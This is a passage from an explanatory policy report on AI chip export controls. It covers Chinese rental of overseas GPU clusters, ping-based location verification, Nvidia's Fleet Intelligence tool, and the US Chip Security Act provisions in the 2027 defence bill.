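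Nvidia set its own limits before the government did. According to Parekh, it asked cloud partners outside China to keep Chinese customers below a share that has varied between 30 and 49 percent, and to push out Chinese managers and investors. If ByteDance used all 36,000 chips in the original plan, it would have about 75 percent of the 48,000 that Aolani expects to run. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's limit, though Nvidia may measure the share differently or may have set the limit after approving the cluster.

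Chip sellers have since gone further than either Nvidia or BIS. Two people told CNBC that sellers now refuse to supply cloud firms that rent any capacity to Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). A seller gains little from checking whether a tenant has 700 H100s or 800 if it could lose its own supply of chips over a mistake.

### Should Chinese companies be able to rent?

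The case for restricting remote access is that the export ban makes little sense without it, because a developer needs only the output of the chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting "a path of least resistance" for organisations that want to get around controls on physical chips. In the ByteDance example, one contract would have given a Chinese company an eighth of what Epoch AI thinks all smugglers delivered in two years.

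Opponents answer that a rented chip stays where someone can see it and switch it off. Aolani could cut off ByteDance's access at any time, whereas the US government can't disable a smuggled server in Shenzhen. Renting also earns money for US companies and keeps Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. Parekh adds that two US administrations knowingly left this route open, so using it was not a crime.

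I find the point about switching off access persuasive for inference but rather weak for training. A company that runs a chatbot on rented chips loses the service when it loses the chips, but one that has finished training a model can copy it to China as a set of files and keep it after losing access. The Diffusion Rule included a control on such files, but BIS never enforced it and removed it in November.

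The operator could always see its tenants, and Nvidia could to some extent. Governments mostly could not, because nobody had to tell them, and the public learned about the Aolani cluster from a newspaper. Licensing could change this if BIS allowed some Chinese tenants on condition that the operator reports what they rent and agrees to cut them off on request. The United States would then have the oversight that defenders of renting have said it already had. It would lose that oversight if the tenants left because BIS refused nearly every application or sellers scared everyone off before they applied.

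The tenants would still want compute, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training onto chips inside China and run finished models abroad. Some of those chips will be Huawei's, and some may be smuggled. This shift would leave US officials with fewer rented clusters to monitor and more hidden ones to find.

The market has already reacted to the rule. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have since delayed or cancelled. Rental prices for Nvidia's B300 have fallen by about 7 percent in a month. That is a small drop if Chinese customers were really renting on the scale ChinaTalk estimates, though many of them can keep renting until February. China has threatened countermeasures.

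Thousands of B300s have also gone up for sale, many originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers, according to Stan. Some Asian operators are looking for American tenants instead. Others want to sell hardware they bought at full price and can no longer rent out as planned. Buyers in China have paid up to twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips. Most sales between locally owned companies in Malaysia now need a US licence, so BIS should learn of those that follow the rules.

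## Can a chip's location be checked after delivery?

An inspector can visit the site the buyer declared to check whether an AI chip is still there. Another method, ping-based location verification, involves sending the chip a message over the internet and timing the reply. The reply time shows the chip's maximum possible distance from the sender, but not its address. The method works only when the chip is switched on and connected.

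### Timing a reply

The method needs a landmark, which is a server at a known place. Each chip also needs a secret key, a long number stored inside it that it can use to sign messages. A matching public key lets anyone confirm the signature but not produce one. A check then has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
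2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm that this chip signed this number.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signature stops another machine closer to the landmark from replying in the chip's place, as long as the key has stayed inside the chip. The distance calculation is simple:

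distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two is there because the signal has to travel out and back. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre and 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds:

200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 km at fibre speed

300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 km at the speed of light in a vacuum

The smaller circle takes in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. The larger one is the safer limit, since nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum and the limit therefore holds for any kind of link. Hainan, China's southern island province, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore. The fastest possible reply from there would take:

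2 × 2,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 13 milliseconds

A reply from Hainan would take about 20 milliseconds through ordinary fibre, so a chip that replies in 4 milliseconds is not in Hainan or anywhere beyond it on the Chinese mainland.

Real replies are slower than these minimums because cables do not run in straight lines, network equipment delays traffic, and the chip takes time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the vacuum limit. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so the landmark can send a hundred challenges and use only the fastest reply, which sets the tightest limit on the chip's distance.

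### What a delay leaves open

A slow reply does not by itself establish where a chip is. If the reply arrives after 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 km away, based on the speed of light in a vacuum. It might be in Shanghai, which is within that range, or in Johor behind a congested connection.

A change in a chip's usual delay is more informative. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discusses this. If a chip that normally replies in 2 milliseconds starts to take 40, someone may have moved it. The data centre may instead have changed its network provider, so an investigator would have a reason to ask questions but no proof of diversion.

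Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must be inside the circle around each one. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the same chip in 1 millisecond, the chip is within 150 km of Kuala Lumpur, which rules out Singapore, about 300 km away.

Ping checks cannot narrow a chip's location to an address. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET say the checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods, depending on the algorithm and the network.

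Even 32 km is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Johor Bahru in Malaysia is across a narrow strait from Singapore, so a ping check could not reliably show which of the two countries a chip near the border was in. This matters little to an American official who only wants to know whether the chip is in China, but more to a Malaysian official who wants to know whether a server has left the country without a permit.

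The method's usefulness also depends on where the landmarks are. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply in less than about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China for a chip in the city. That allows very little time for signing or network delays. A landmark in Singapore could not rule out China for that chip. IAPS warns that planning a network of landmarks is "not a trivial issue", and that whoever runs it would have to revise the plan as internet traffic patterns change.

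IAPS therefore distinguishes locating a chip anywhere in the world, which is difficult and still has unsolved problems, from confirming that a chip is outside a restricted country. The second task is easier, and IAPS thinks chip designers should probably add this ability as soon as possible. Its example uses real ping times for Japan and China, which are separated by sea. Confirming that a chip is outside China would be harder in most of northern Vietnam, because the two countries share a land border.

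### Why not use GPS?

A phone can find its own position to within a few metres, so a method with an error of at least 10 km looks like a strange choice. The reason is that the chip's owner may be lying. GPS was built for people who want to know where they are, and a smuggler wants somebody else to get the wrong answer. IAPS compares three families of methods:

| Method | How it finds the location | Usual precision | Main weaknesses |
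| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPS and similar systems | A device calculates its position from satellite signals and reports it | About 3 to 100 metres | Easy to fake, and satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre |
| Network topology | A device reports nearby mobile masts, wifi routers or its internet address | About 50 to 500 metres in good conditions | Depends on insecure public infrastructure and usually needs an antenna |
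| Ping checks | Landmarks time the device's signed replies | About 10 to 1,000 km | Imprecise, and needs many secure landmarks |

A ping check is harder to falsify because it relies on a physical limit. It also probably needs no new hardware in the chip.

IAPS would still accept GPS or network data from owners with a lot to lose, such as a large international company under close supervision. It advises against relying on either method alone when the owner has a moderate or strong incentive to cheat.

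### The CSET study

The most thorough assessment so far is a September 2026 CSET study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They reviewed five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory-management tools and geolocation, which includes GPS, network topology and ping checks.

They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means that an outsider can confirm the result, the result is close enough to the truth, a dishonest owner would find it hard to falsify, and officials can run the check again. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping checks currently meet all four criteria. The other methods fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

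This rules out the methods most convenient for companies. A company's stock list costs almost nothing to produce and may be accurate, but it comes from the party under suspicion. A video call has a similar weakness because the person holding the camera decides what the inspector sees.

The researchers compared the costs of the two remaining methods, physical inspections and ping checks, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. For each scenario, they calculated each method's cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks in any scenario.

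This result is strong because the ranking does not depend on one favourable set of assumptions. But the ranking measures value for money, so a method can come first and still miss a lot of smuggling. The simulations also depend on the modeller's idea of how smugglers behave, and running more of them does not change that. No country has yet operated a mandatory ping system whose results could test the model.

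CSET recommends ping checks for routine monitoring and physical inspections to follow up leads. It concludes that the combination would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also expects ping checks to scale better as the number of chips grows. One landmark can check a thousand additional chips, while an inspector has to make more visits.

According to the study, checks would generate leads by flagging chips outside their intended locations, and would make smuggling more expensive because smugglers would have to spend money to get around them. Feldgoise said the added expense could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much is "unknowable". The simulations counted detected chips, so their results would understate the benefit of a system that deterred smugglers without catching them.

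The researchers propose that BIS let each responsible company choose its own method at first, rather than impose ping checks immediately, so that industry can develop and test the options. After a trial period, BIS could either require the best one or leave the choice open. To avoid conflicts of interest, they also want a third party certified by BIS to run the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports. If Nvidia ran the system alone, it would have a conflict because every diverted chip it found would be one it had sold, and it might lose a customer as a result.

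CSET is more cautious about location checks than most of their supporters. It writes that the checks have "significant shortcomings" that limit their effectiveness and net value, and that these have received too little attention. Besides limited accuracy, the main shortcoming is that a chip's location does not show who is using it. One can therefore consider ping checks the best available method and still doubt that they are worth having.

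### Sending someone to look

Physical inspection is the older method. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to have employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. This was expensive and open to abuse, and would be hard to do for millions of chips.

An inspector does not have to examine every chip, however. Suppose a company should have 10,000 chips at a site but has secretly sold 500 of them. The inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random from the sales records and asks to see those chips. The chance that at least one is missing is:

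1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 percent

Sampling works only if the inspector has a reliable list of serial numbers and the company doesn't learn in advance which ones the inspector will choose. It reduces the number of chips to check at each site, but not the number of sites to visit. Visiting 1,000 sites twice a year would take 2,000 visits, more than all the end-use checks BIS completed in 2023 for all controlled products.

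A visit can reveal things that a ping cannot, such as whose staff run the site and whether any racks are empty. But inspectors can be fooled, and prosecutors describe replicas in the Super Micro case that were meant to fool them. An inspector who made each machine sign a challenge would have caught the deception, because a replica with no chip inside could not have signed one.

The best argument for combining the two methods is that ping checks can cover many chips every day, and inspectors can then visit the few sites where something looks wrong. Avellar and Grunewald also propose a range of methods rather than a single one, and chose those the government could put into practice in about a year.

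### Is one million dollars enough?

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only ping system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Spread over a million chips, that is less than a dollar per chip, compared with the tens of thousands of dollars that a single H100 costs.

The sum is also tiny beside the $140 million in profit that CNAS attributes to smugglers in just three cases.

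CSET calls the cost "non-trivial", which suggests a higher figure than IAPS's, but IAPS priced only the technical system. CSET's recommended arrangement also needs inspectors to follow up leads and a body to update each chip's intended location after every resale. Staff are likely to cost far more than the software, because somebody has to contact the operator each time a chip fails a check. An estimate of $1 million is plausible for a trial on chips at high risk of diversion, which IAPS suggests as a starting point, but much too low for a worldwide enforcement programme.

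### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The closest thing to such a system in commercial use is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia introduced in 2025 mainly to keep GPUs running well. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data over the internet to a service that Nvidia hosts, and the customer views the results on a dashboard. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

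According to Nvidia, the data cover power use, temperature, utilisation, memory and network faults, and software versions. The agent can read this information but cannot change the machine's settings. When Nvidia first described the product, it stressed that the service was opt-in and that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology or kill switches. A few months earlier, the Chinese government had summoned the company over suspicions that its chips had such features.

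Two functions matter for export controls. One is attestation, in which the GPU measures its own configuration and signs the measurements with a certificate stored on the device. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Customers can run this check daily or on demand. A pass means that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, the basic software built into it, but it does not show where the GPU is.

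The service estimates a GPU's location from the delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that the result is about as accurate as looking up an internet address, which usually gives the right country but often the wrong city. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* adds that the tool combines delay with other server data to assess whether chips are at authorised sites.

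The dashboard also groups machines by place, but the customer supplies these labels. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, a new machine appears as "Unassigned" until the customer puts it in a "compute zone", such as a data centre or a country. The customer can choose how long to keep the data, with a default of 365 days. These settings are sensible for a maintenance tool but weak for enforcement, and an auditor would have to rely on the measured delay and the signed identity, not on the zone names.

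Signed identity is not available for every chip. Fleet Intelligence supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-centre GPUs, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can monitor the H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips, but cannot attest to them. It does not support the older A100, which made up about a third of the smuggled chips in CNAS's model for 2024. Coverage will improve as data centres replace their hardware, and about half of the chips in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate for 2025 were already Blackwells.

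### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia has been requiring the tool in more cases. On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported, citing Bloomberg, that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies, like Aolani, whose main business is renting out GPUs.

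Customers can use the records to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where the chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive the data at other times. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia also has not given a start date, listed the chips the requirement covers, or explained what happens to a company that refuses.

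Operators had installed the tool on more than 100,000 GPUs by the end of November. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 GPUs. The 100,000 figure is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data, although that total includes chips from other makers.

The new requirement should raise the number considerably, and at least some in the industry are willing to comply. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), he said his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for chips. He was less happy about the wider US rules, which add another layer of compliance for honest customers who have already passed screening.

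But the requirement applies only to cloud companies that Nvidia knows about. It doesn't cover a shell company that buys servers through a reseller and sends them to Shenzhen, and that company's customers have no reason to install the agent. Nvidia says it will also continue to visit customer sites after delivery, which could cover some buyers that the software does not. It had stopped selling to Megaspeed after such visits raised concerns.

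The chip industry has no settled public view on whether location checks can work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates in a proposed US law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, recalls that Nvidia's private reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), a summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster has an interest in the answer and said that Nvidia never put anything in writing. Still, Nvidia's decision to use Fleet Intelligence against smuggling makes it hard to argue that the technology is infeasible. "Untested" is a fairer criticism, because nobody outside the company has published a test of how well the tool locates chips.

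### Trackers in the crates

US investigators have also used a much simpler method, hiding location trackers in AI chip shipments, which Reuters reported on in August 2025. The report, reprinted in Harapan Daily as *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, cites two people with direct knowledge of the practice, who said investigators used trackers only in selected shipments already under investigation. The shipments included hardware from Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

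A tracker follows a crate or a server, not a chip, and stops being useful once somebody finds it or unpacks the hardware. But it works in transit, when the chips are switched off and a ping check could not reach them, and it needs no cooperation from the buyer. If a server declared for Malaysia goes on to Hong Kong, investigators get a dated record of the route that they can use to build a case.

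Trackers cannot show how many chips are being diverted overall, because investigators place them in shipments that already look suspicious. If half of the tracked shipments ended up in China, that would not mean half of all shipments did.

### What the checks would miss

The cases and practices in earlier sections give some idea of where a ping system would help. The table assumes that the system covers every chip and that someone has a list of where each chip should be.

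| What happens | Result of a ping check |
| --- | --- |
| A smuggler moves a server from Malaysia to Shenzhen and connects it to the internet | The replies are too slow to confirm that it is in Malaysia, so it becomes a lead |
| The server goes to Shenzhen and stays offline | No reply |
| An honest operator keeps spare servers in a warehouse | No reply |
| A company fills its racks with replicas | No signed reply |
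| A company sells the server to its neighbour | No change |
| A Chinese company rents the server over a network | No change |

Measurements from the landmark can't distinguish the second row from the third. A chip may not respond because it is broken, in storage, on a network that its owner isolates for security, or in China. The same uncertainty would have applied to Megaspeed's missing 50,000 GPUs. An inspector could resolve it by asking to see the chips that don't respond.

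A chip's failure to reply is still useful information if officials know which chips should reply. IAPS suggests combining ping checks with a central chip register, and thinks this would make large-scale deception impractical for most smugglers without government backing. Without a register, nobody would notice that a chip that had never been enrolled was not replying.

Another weakness is that anyone who obtained the chip's secret key could have another machine sign replies for it, and the landmark would then measure the distance to the wrong machine. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its keys. They propose instead identifying each GPU by a hardware fingerprint based on small differences between individual chips. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in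 small-scale tests, but a worldwide system would have to distinguish between millions of chips of the same model, which is much harder.

IAPS accepts that technically advanced adversaries could also manipulate the delays. It expects ping checks to discourage most smugglers from trying, but this is untested because smugglers have not yet faced such a system. Buyers who will pay double for a smuggled chip could presumably also pay for technical help.

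False alarms could be a bigger practical problem than sophisticated cheating. Suppose a system checks a million chips every day and 0.1 percent of the honest ones fail because of network faults or repairs:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alarms a day

BIS could not investigate each of these failures separately. But many would come from the same building on the same day, and one call to the operator might explain several hundred. Officials could also wait for a week of failures before acting, though that would give a smuggler an extra week.

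Even if the system worked perfectly, it would not detect the cases in the last two rows of the table. If ByteDance had used all 36,000 B200s planned for Aolani's cluster in Malaysia, every chip could still have replied on time from the correct location.

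## What would the US chip-tracking bill require, and what are the objections?

Nvidia makes some of its customers run location software, but no US law imposes a general duty to check where exported AI chips are. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, to make companies show that the data-centre AI chips they export have not ended up in China or another forbidden country. Congressional negotiators put a version of the Act into the US defence bill for 2027 and released the text on 8 December 2026. As of 9 December, neither chamber had voted on it.

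### How the bill changed

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version of the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. In June 2026, he offered a much longer text for the House's defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026).

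| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for requiring checks | 180 days after the bill becomes law | One year |
| What the check must establish | Where the chip is | Whether the chip has illegally gone to a "destination of concern" |
| If something looks wrong | Licence holders must report it promptly | Commerce may require companies to report failed checks |
| Who must supply data about chips | Licence holders | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting them |
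| Stronger measures to study later | Include checking what a chip is computing, and altering chips that someone obtained illegally | Names neither |
| Chips covered | All in the listed export-control classes | Only those designed or marketed for data centres |

The second row may matter most. A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, or any other country that Commerce adds. If a Malaysian cloud company illegally hands its servers to the local branch of a Chinese firm, the chips stay in Malaysia and would pass the check.

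Commerce also gained more say over how strict the checks will be. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 required verification "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). By June the standard was "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" of a report that Commerce has to write.

If the president signed the June text on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have until 29 July 2027 to finish that report, until 27 September to propose regulations and until the end of the year to issue them. The May 2025 bill, if signed the same day, would have required checks by 29 June 2027. Under the June text, Commerce would also study stronger checks, with the first results due by the end of 2028. It could then take up to two more years to require those checks.

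### Audits, attestations or pings

The June text lists several kinds of check. Someone can regularly inspect or count the chips at the government-approved site. A US company, or another company that Commerce considers reliable, can regularly attest that all its chips are accounted for. A trusted landmark server can ping the chips. Commerce can also accept any other method or combination of methods that gives "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

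Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies. Microsoft might only have to sign a statement about its chips in Dublin, while Aolani might face ping checks and inspections in Malaysia. That would make sense, because large American cloud companies are less likely to lose track of their chips and have more to lose by lying. But a signed statement still comes from the company being checked, and CSET found that only physical inspections and ping checks met all its criteria.

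The bill lets a US company attest only if it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Super Micro is a US company, but it could not have vouched for the servers it sold to Company-1, because it no longer controlled them.

In the final regulations, Commerce could require companies to tell BIS whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is somewhere it is allowed to be, after giving them reasonable time to fix the fault. Without this requirement, a company could notice that 500 chips had stopped responding and have no duty under the Act to tell anyone.

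### A record of every chip

Both versions of the bill would let the Commerce Department keep a record of covered chips that includes "the location and current end-user of each such product". This may be the bill's most useful power for tracking, though it is the least noticed. The department could also verify who owns an exported chip and where it is.

The two versions of the bill differ in which companies Commerce could ask for the data. The May 2025 version covered only companies with a licence or other authorisation. That would have left out many sales to Malaysian-owned buyers, because those sales did not normally need a licence at the time. Under the June text, Commerce could ask Nvidia for serial numbers, a server maker which chips it put in which server, and a distributor who bought the server. An official could then combine records that separate companies now hold.

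In the Megaspeed case, such a record could have let investigators demand to see the 50,000 missing GPUs by serial number.

But Commerce would not have to keep the record. The June text sets no deadline for starting one and no schedule for updating it. BIS could use the power fully or hardly at all, and it already has few people for its existing work.

The record might also miss some chips that are already abroad. Commerce could demand data about chips "being exported, re-exported, or in-country-transferred", which may exclude a server that has been in Johor since 2025 and stays with the same user. The record also might not show who rents the chips. For example, the end user of Aolani's cluster, as BIS uses the term, is Aolani, not ByteDance.

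### What the June text leaves out

The June text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches (which disable a chip remotely), geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Chip manufacturers such as TSMC have no duties under it unless they also design the chips.

These clauses mean only that the Act does not tell Commerce to require kill switches, which is narrower than a ban. Another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. The Act therefore does not guarantee customers that no US agency will ever require a kill switch.

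The June text does not apply to chips inside the United States. Under that text, the seller in the Florida smuggling case could have delivered the GPUs to the alleged front company in Tampa without any check, and the smugglers would probably not have set up a check themselves before exporting the chips illegally. Nvidia could close part of this gap by putting the same software on every chip it sells, but the Act would not require this.

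The Commerce Secretary could also waive any of the requirements to protect US competitiveness. The Secretary would have to find that the checks place an undue burden on US companies and conflict with national security interests, and that existing export-control powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips the Act does not cover. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions are demanding, but an administration that met them could waive all the requirements.

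### The defence bill of December 2026

Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. In 2025, however, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add three bills to the defence bill: the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the three bills just before Jensen Huang's hearing in December, and the hostile questioning there gave them further momentum.

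The resulting bill, Rogers's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would require businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) adds that exported data-centre AI chips would need a security mechanism for detecting diversion, and that this could apply to the Nvidia chips that South Korean companies buy.

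Neither report gives the deadline, the accepted kinds of check or the conditions for a waiver. The June text is a guide to what Congress intended, but the negotiators may have changed any of these terms. A "security mechanism" need not be inside the chip, since the June definition included site audits.

The Business Times wrote on 9 December that the measures were on track to pass within days. The House could vote that week, but the bill would still need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, lawmakers will have to reintroduce it.

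### What the AI OVERWATCH Act adds

Banks, Warren and colleagues' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) is mainly about which chips China may buy, but it would also give Congress records of proposed sales. The Senate text of April would require BIS to send two congressional committees a copy of each application to sell covered chips to a Chinese company at least 30 days before approving it. The copy would include the number of chips, their technical characteristics and the end user. Busan Ilbo reports that the December bill set the notice period at 15 days.

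Such a notice would have given committee staff time to look up New Matrix before BIS approved it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee did not release the approval records until November 2026, months after BIS granted the licences.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) would also let Congress block a sale by passing a joint resolution. The resolution could include no licensing details except the quantity, the type of chip and the end user. Since joint resolutions are public, outsiders would learn details of a disputed sale that BIS normally keeps confidential.

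In other countries, the April text could leave BIS with fewer records. US companies that Commerce designates as trusted would no longer need licences for chips they own and control in most of the world. To qualify, they would have to keep most of their computing power in the United States, screen their customers and undergo an annual audit or submit an attestation. BIS would no longer receive licence applications for these chips and would have to rely on the yearly checks.

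The December bill also covers remote access. According to Busan Ilbo, it would require a Commerce licence for Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad above a certain scale. This resembles BIS's November rule, but the bill would put the requirement into statute.

### Two simpler proposals

Under CNAS's 2025 proposal, companies would notify BIS whenever they export or re-export a controlled chip or sell it to a new owner. This needs no new technology, and BIS could probably require it without a new law, because it already demands notices or reports for some sales.

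A stand-alone chip register would go further and record each chip's current location and end user. IAPS and several groups that work on international agreements have proposed versions of this. The table compares both ideas with the June text.

| What happens | Notices of exports and sales | Chip register | Checks under the June text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company sells an installed server to its neighbour | BIS learns the new owner | Shows the new owner | No change |
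| The owner moves a server to another site in the same country | No notice | Shows the new site | An audit would notice, but a ping check might not |
| A smuggler sends a server to Shenzhen and tells nobody | No notice | Lists the old site until someone counts | An audit or ping check should find it missing |
| A data centre has held its chips since 2025 | No notice until it sells or exports them | Lists them, if owners must declare existing chips | No check until the chips cross a border or change user |

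If Commerce used its power to keep a record, the last column would catch the sale in the first row as well.

Notices are cheap, but mistakes add up. Suppose that each chip changes hands four times and sellers file 95 percent of the required notices:

0.95^4 ≈ 81 percent

BIS would have a complete history for only about four chips in five, even if the missing notices were all honest oversights. Smugglers would lower that share, since they are the least likely to file. A register avoids this build-up of errors if someone regularly counts the chips and corrects the list. It takes more work because someone has to do the counting and owners must declare the chips they already have.

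BIS could start with notices and later turn them into a register by adding an opening inventory and regular counts. The June text gives Commerce most of the powers needed for this, but only the checks are compulsory.

### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026 because it considered the tracking mandates new, untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Foster contradicts the last objection, saying Nvidia gave private assurances that chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

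The bill's wording answers the association's complaint better than a private conversation does. Companies could comply through audits, which are feasible and not new, and the March version already allowed this. Both of Huizenga's texts also limit the first round of checks to techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. The complaint therefore applies mainly to ping checks, which can still fairly be called "untested". But if Commerce gave up on pings, it would have to pay for many more inspections or rely on the word of more companies.

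### Security holes and surveillance

Any function that lets an outsider query a chip gives hackers something to attack. A ping check needs only a signed reply, so its software doesn't need to change the chip's settings or read a customer's data. The May 2025 bill gave more cause for concern because it would have had Commerce study ways to check what chips were computing and to alter illegally obtained ones. The June text requires Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks in any stronger checks.

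The record is a bigger privacy risk than the pings because it could contain the location and user of every covered chip abroad, while a ping gives only a rough location. Spies and thieves would want a copy. The June text applies the confidentiality rules that already cover licence applications, so the public could not request the list. But Congress can still obtain such information, and the House committee published licensing records in November, which might reasonably worry a foreign data-centre company.

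### Lost sales and other countries' laws

Customers who dislike tracking could buy chips that the United States does not track, such as Huawei's. US companies would then lose sales, and BIS would know less about the world's compute. The competitiveness waiver is one reply to this objection. The bill would also require Commerce to recommend whether buyers of chips with security mechanisms could get easier access to US hardware. A Gulf company that now waits for a licence might accept location checks in return for faster deliveries.

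Demand for Nvidia's chips also seems strong enough to survive some inconvenience to buyers. Buyers in China have paid up to twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled Nvidia chips, although they could buy Chinese chips legally. An honest customer elsewhere probably wouldn't switch supplier over a small program on its servers, though it might over frequent inspections. Some conservative groups see no conflict between tighter controls and US leadership in chips. American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation wrote to House leaders to support stronger export controls in the defence bill.

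A company can also face conflicting demands from two governments, because some countries require certain data to stay within their borders or restrict what companies may disclose about customers. Under the June text, Commerce must explain how its rules would work there and offer flexibility where local law requires it. For example, an inspector could check serial numbers on site and report only whether any were missing. But generous exceptions would help smugglers, who could route chips through the country with the most lenient rules.

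Host governments may want something in return for letting US inspectors in. Malaysia has asked Washington for the names of Malaysian chip importers, which Commerce could supply from its record. The bill's June text does not require Commerce to share that record, and a government that cannot see it has less reason to admit inspectors.

### Beijing's protests

China objected when senators moved to add the three bills to the defence bill, Chow (2026) reported in July 2026 in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. A year earlier, China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown functions in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had them.

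The alleged functions closely resembled parts of the May 2025 bill, which Huizenga had introduced two months before the questioning. But the bill was not law, so it could not have required them in the H20. The June text no longer mentions altering chips, though location checks would still apply to chips legally exported to China.

Beijing could respond by telling Chinese companies not to buy those chips. That would hurt Nvidia, but perhaps not much, because the Chinese government already discourages such purchases and Nvidia's legal sales of H200s in China have been small. Beijing's response would not stop BIS from requiring checks in Malaysia or Thailand, which most of the alleged diversion routes pass through. China's opposition would be a much more serious obstacle to a register under an international agreement, which would need Chinese cooperation.

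### Too weak and too slow

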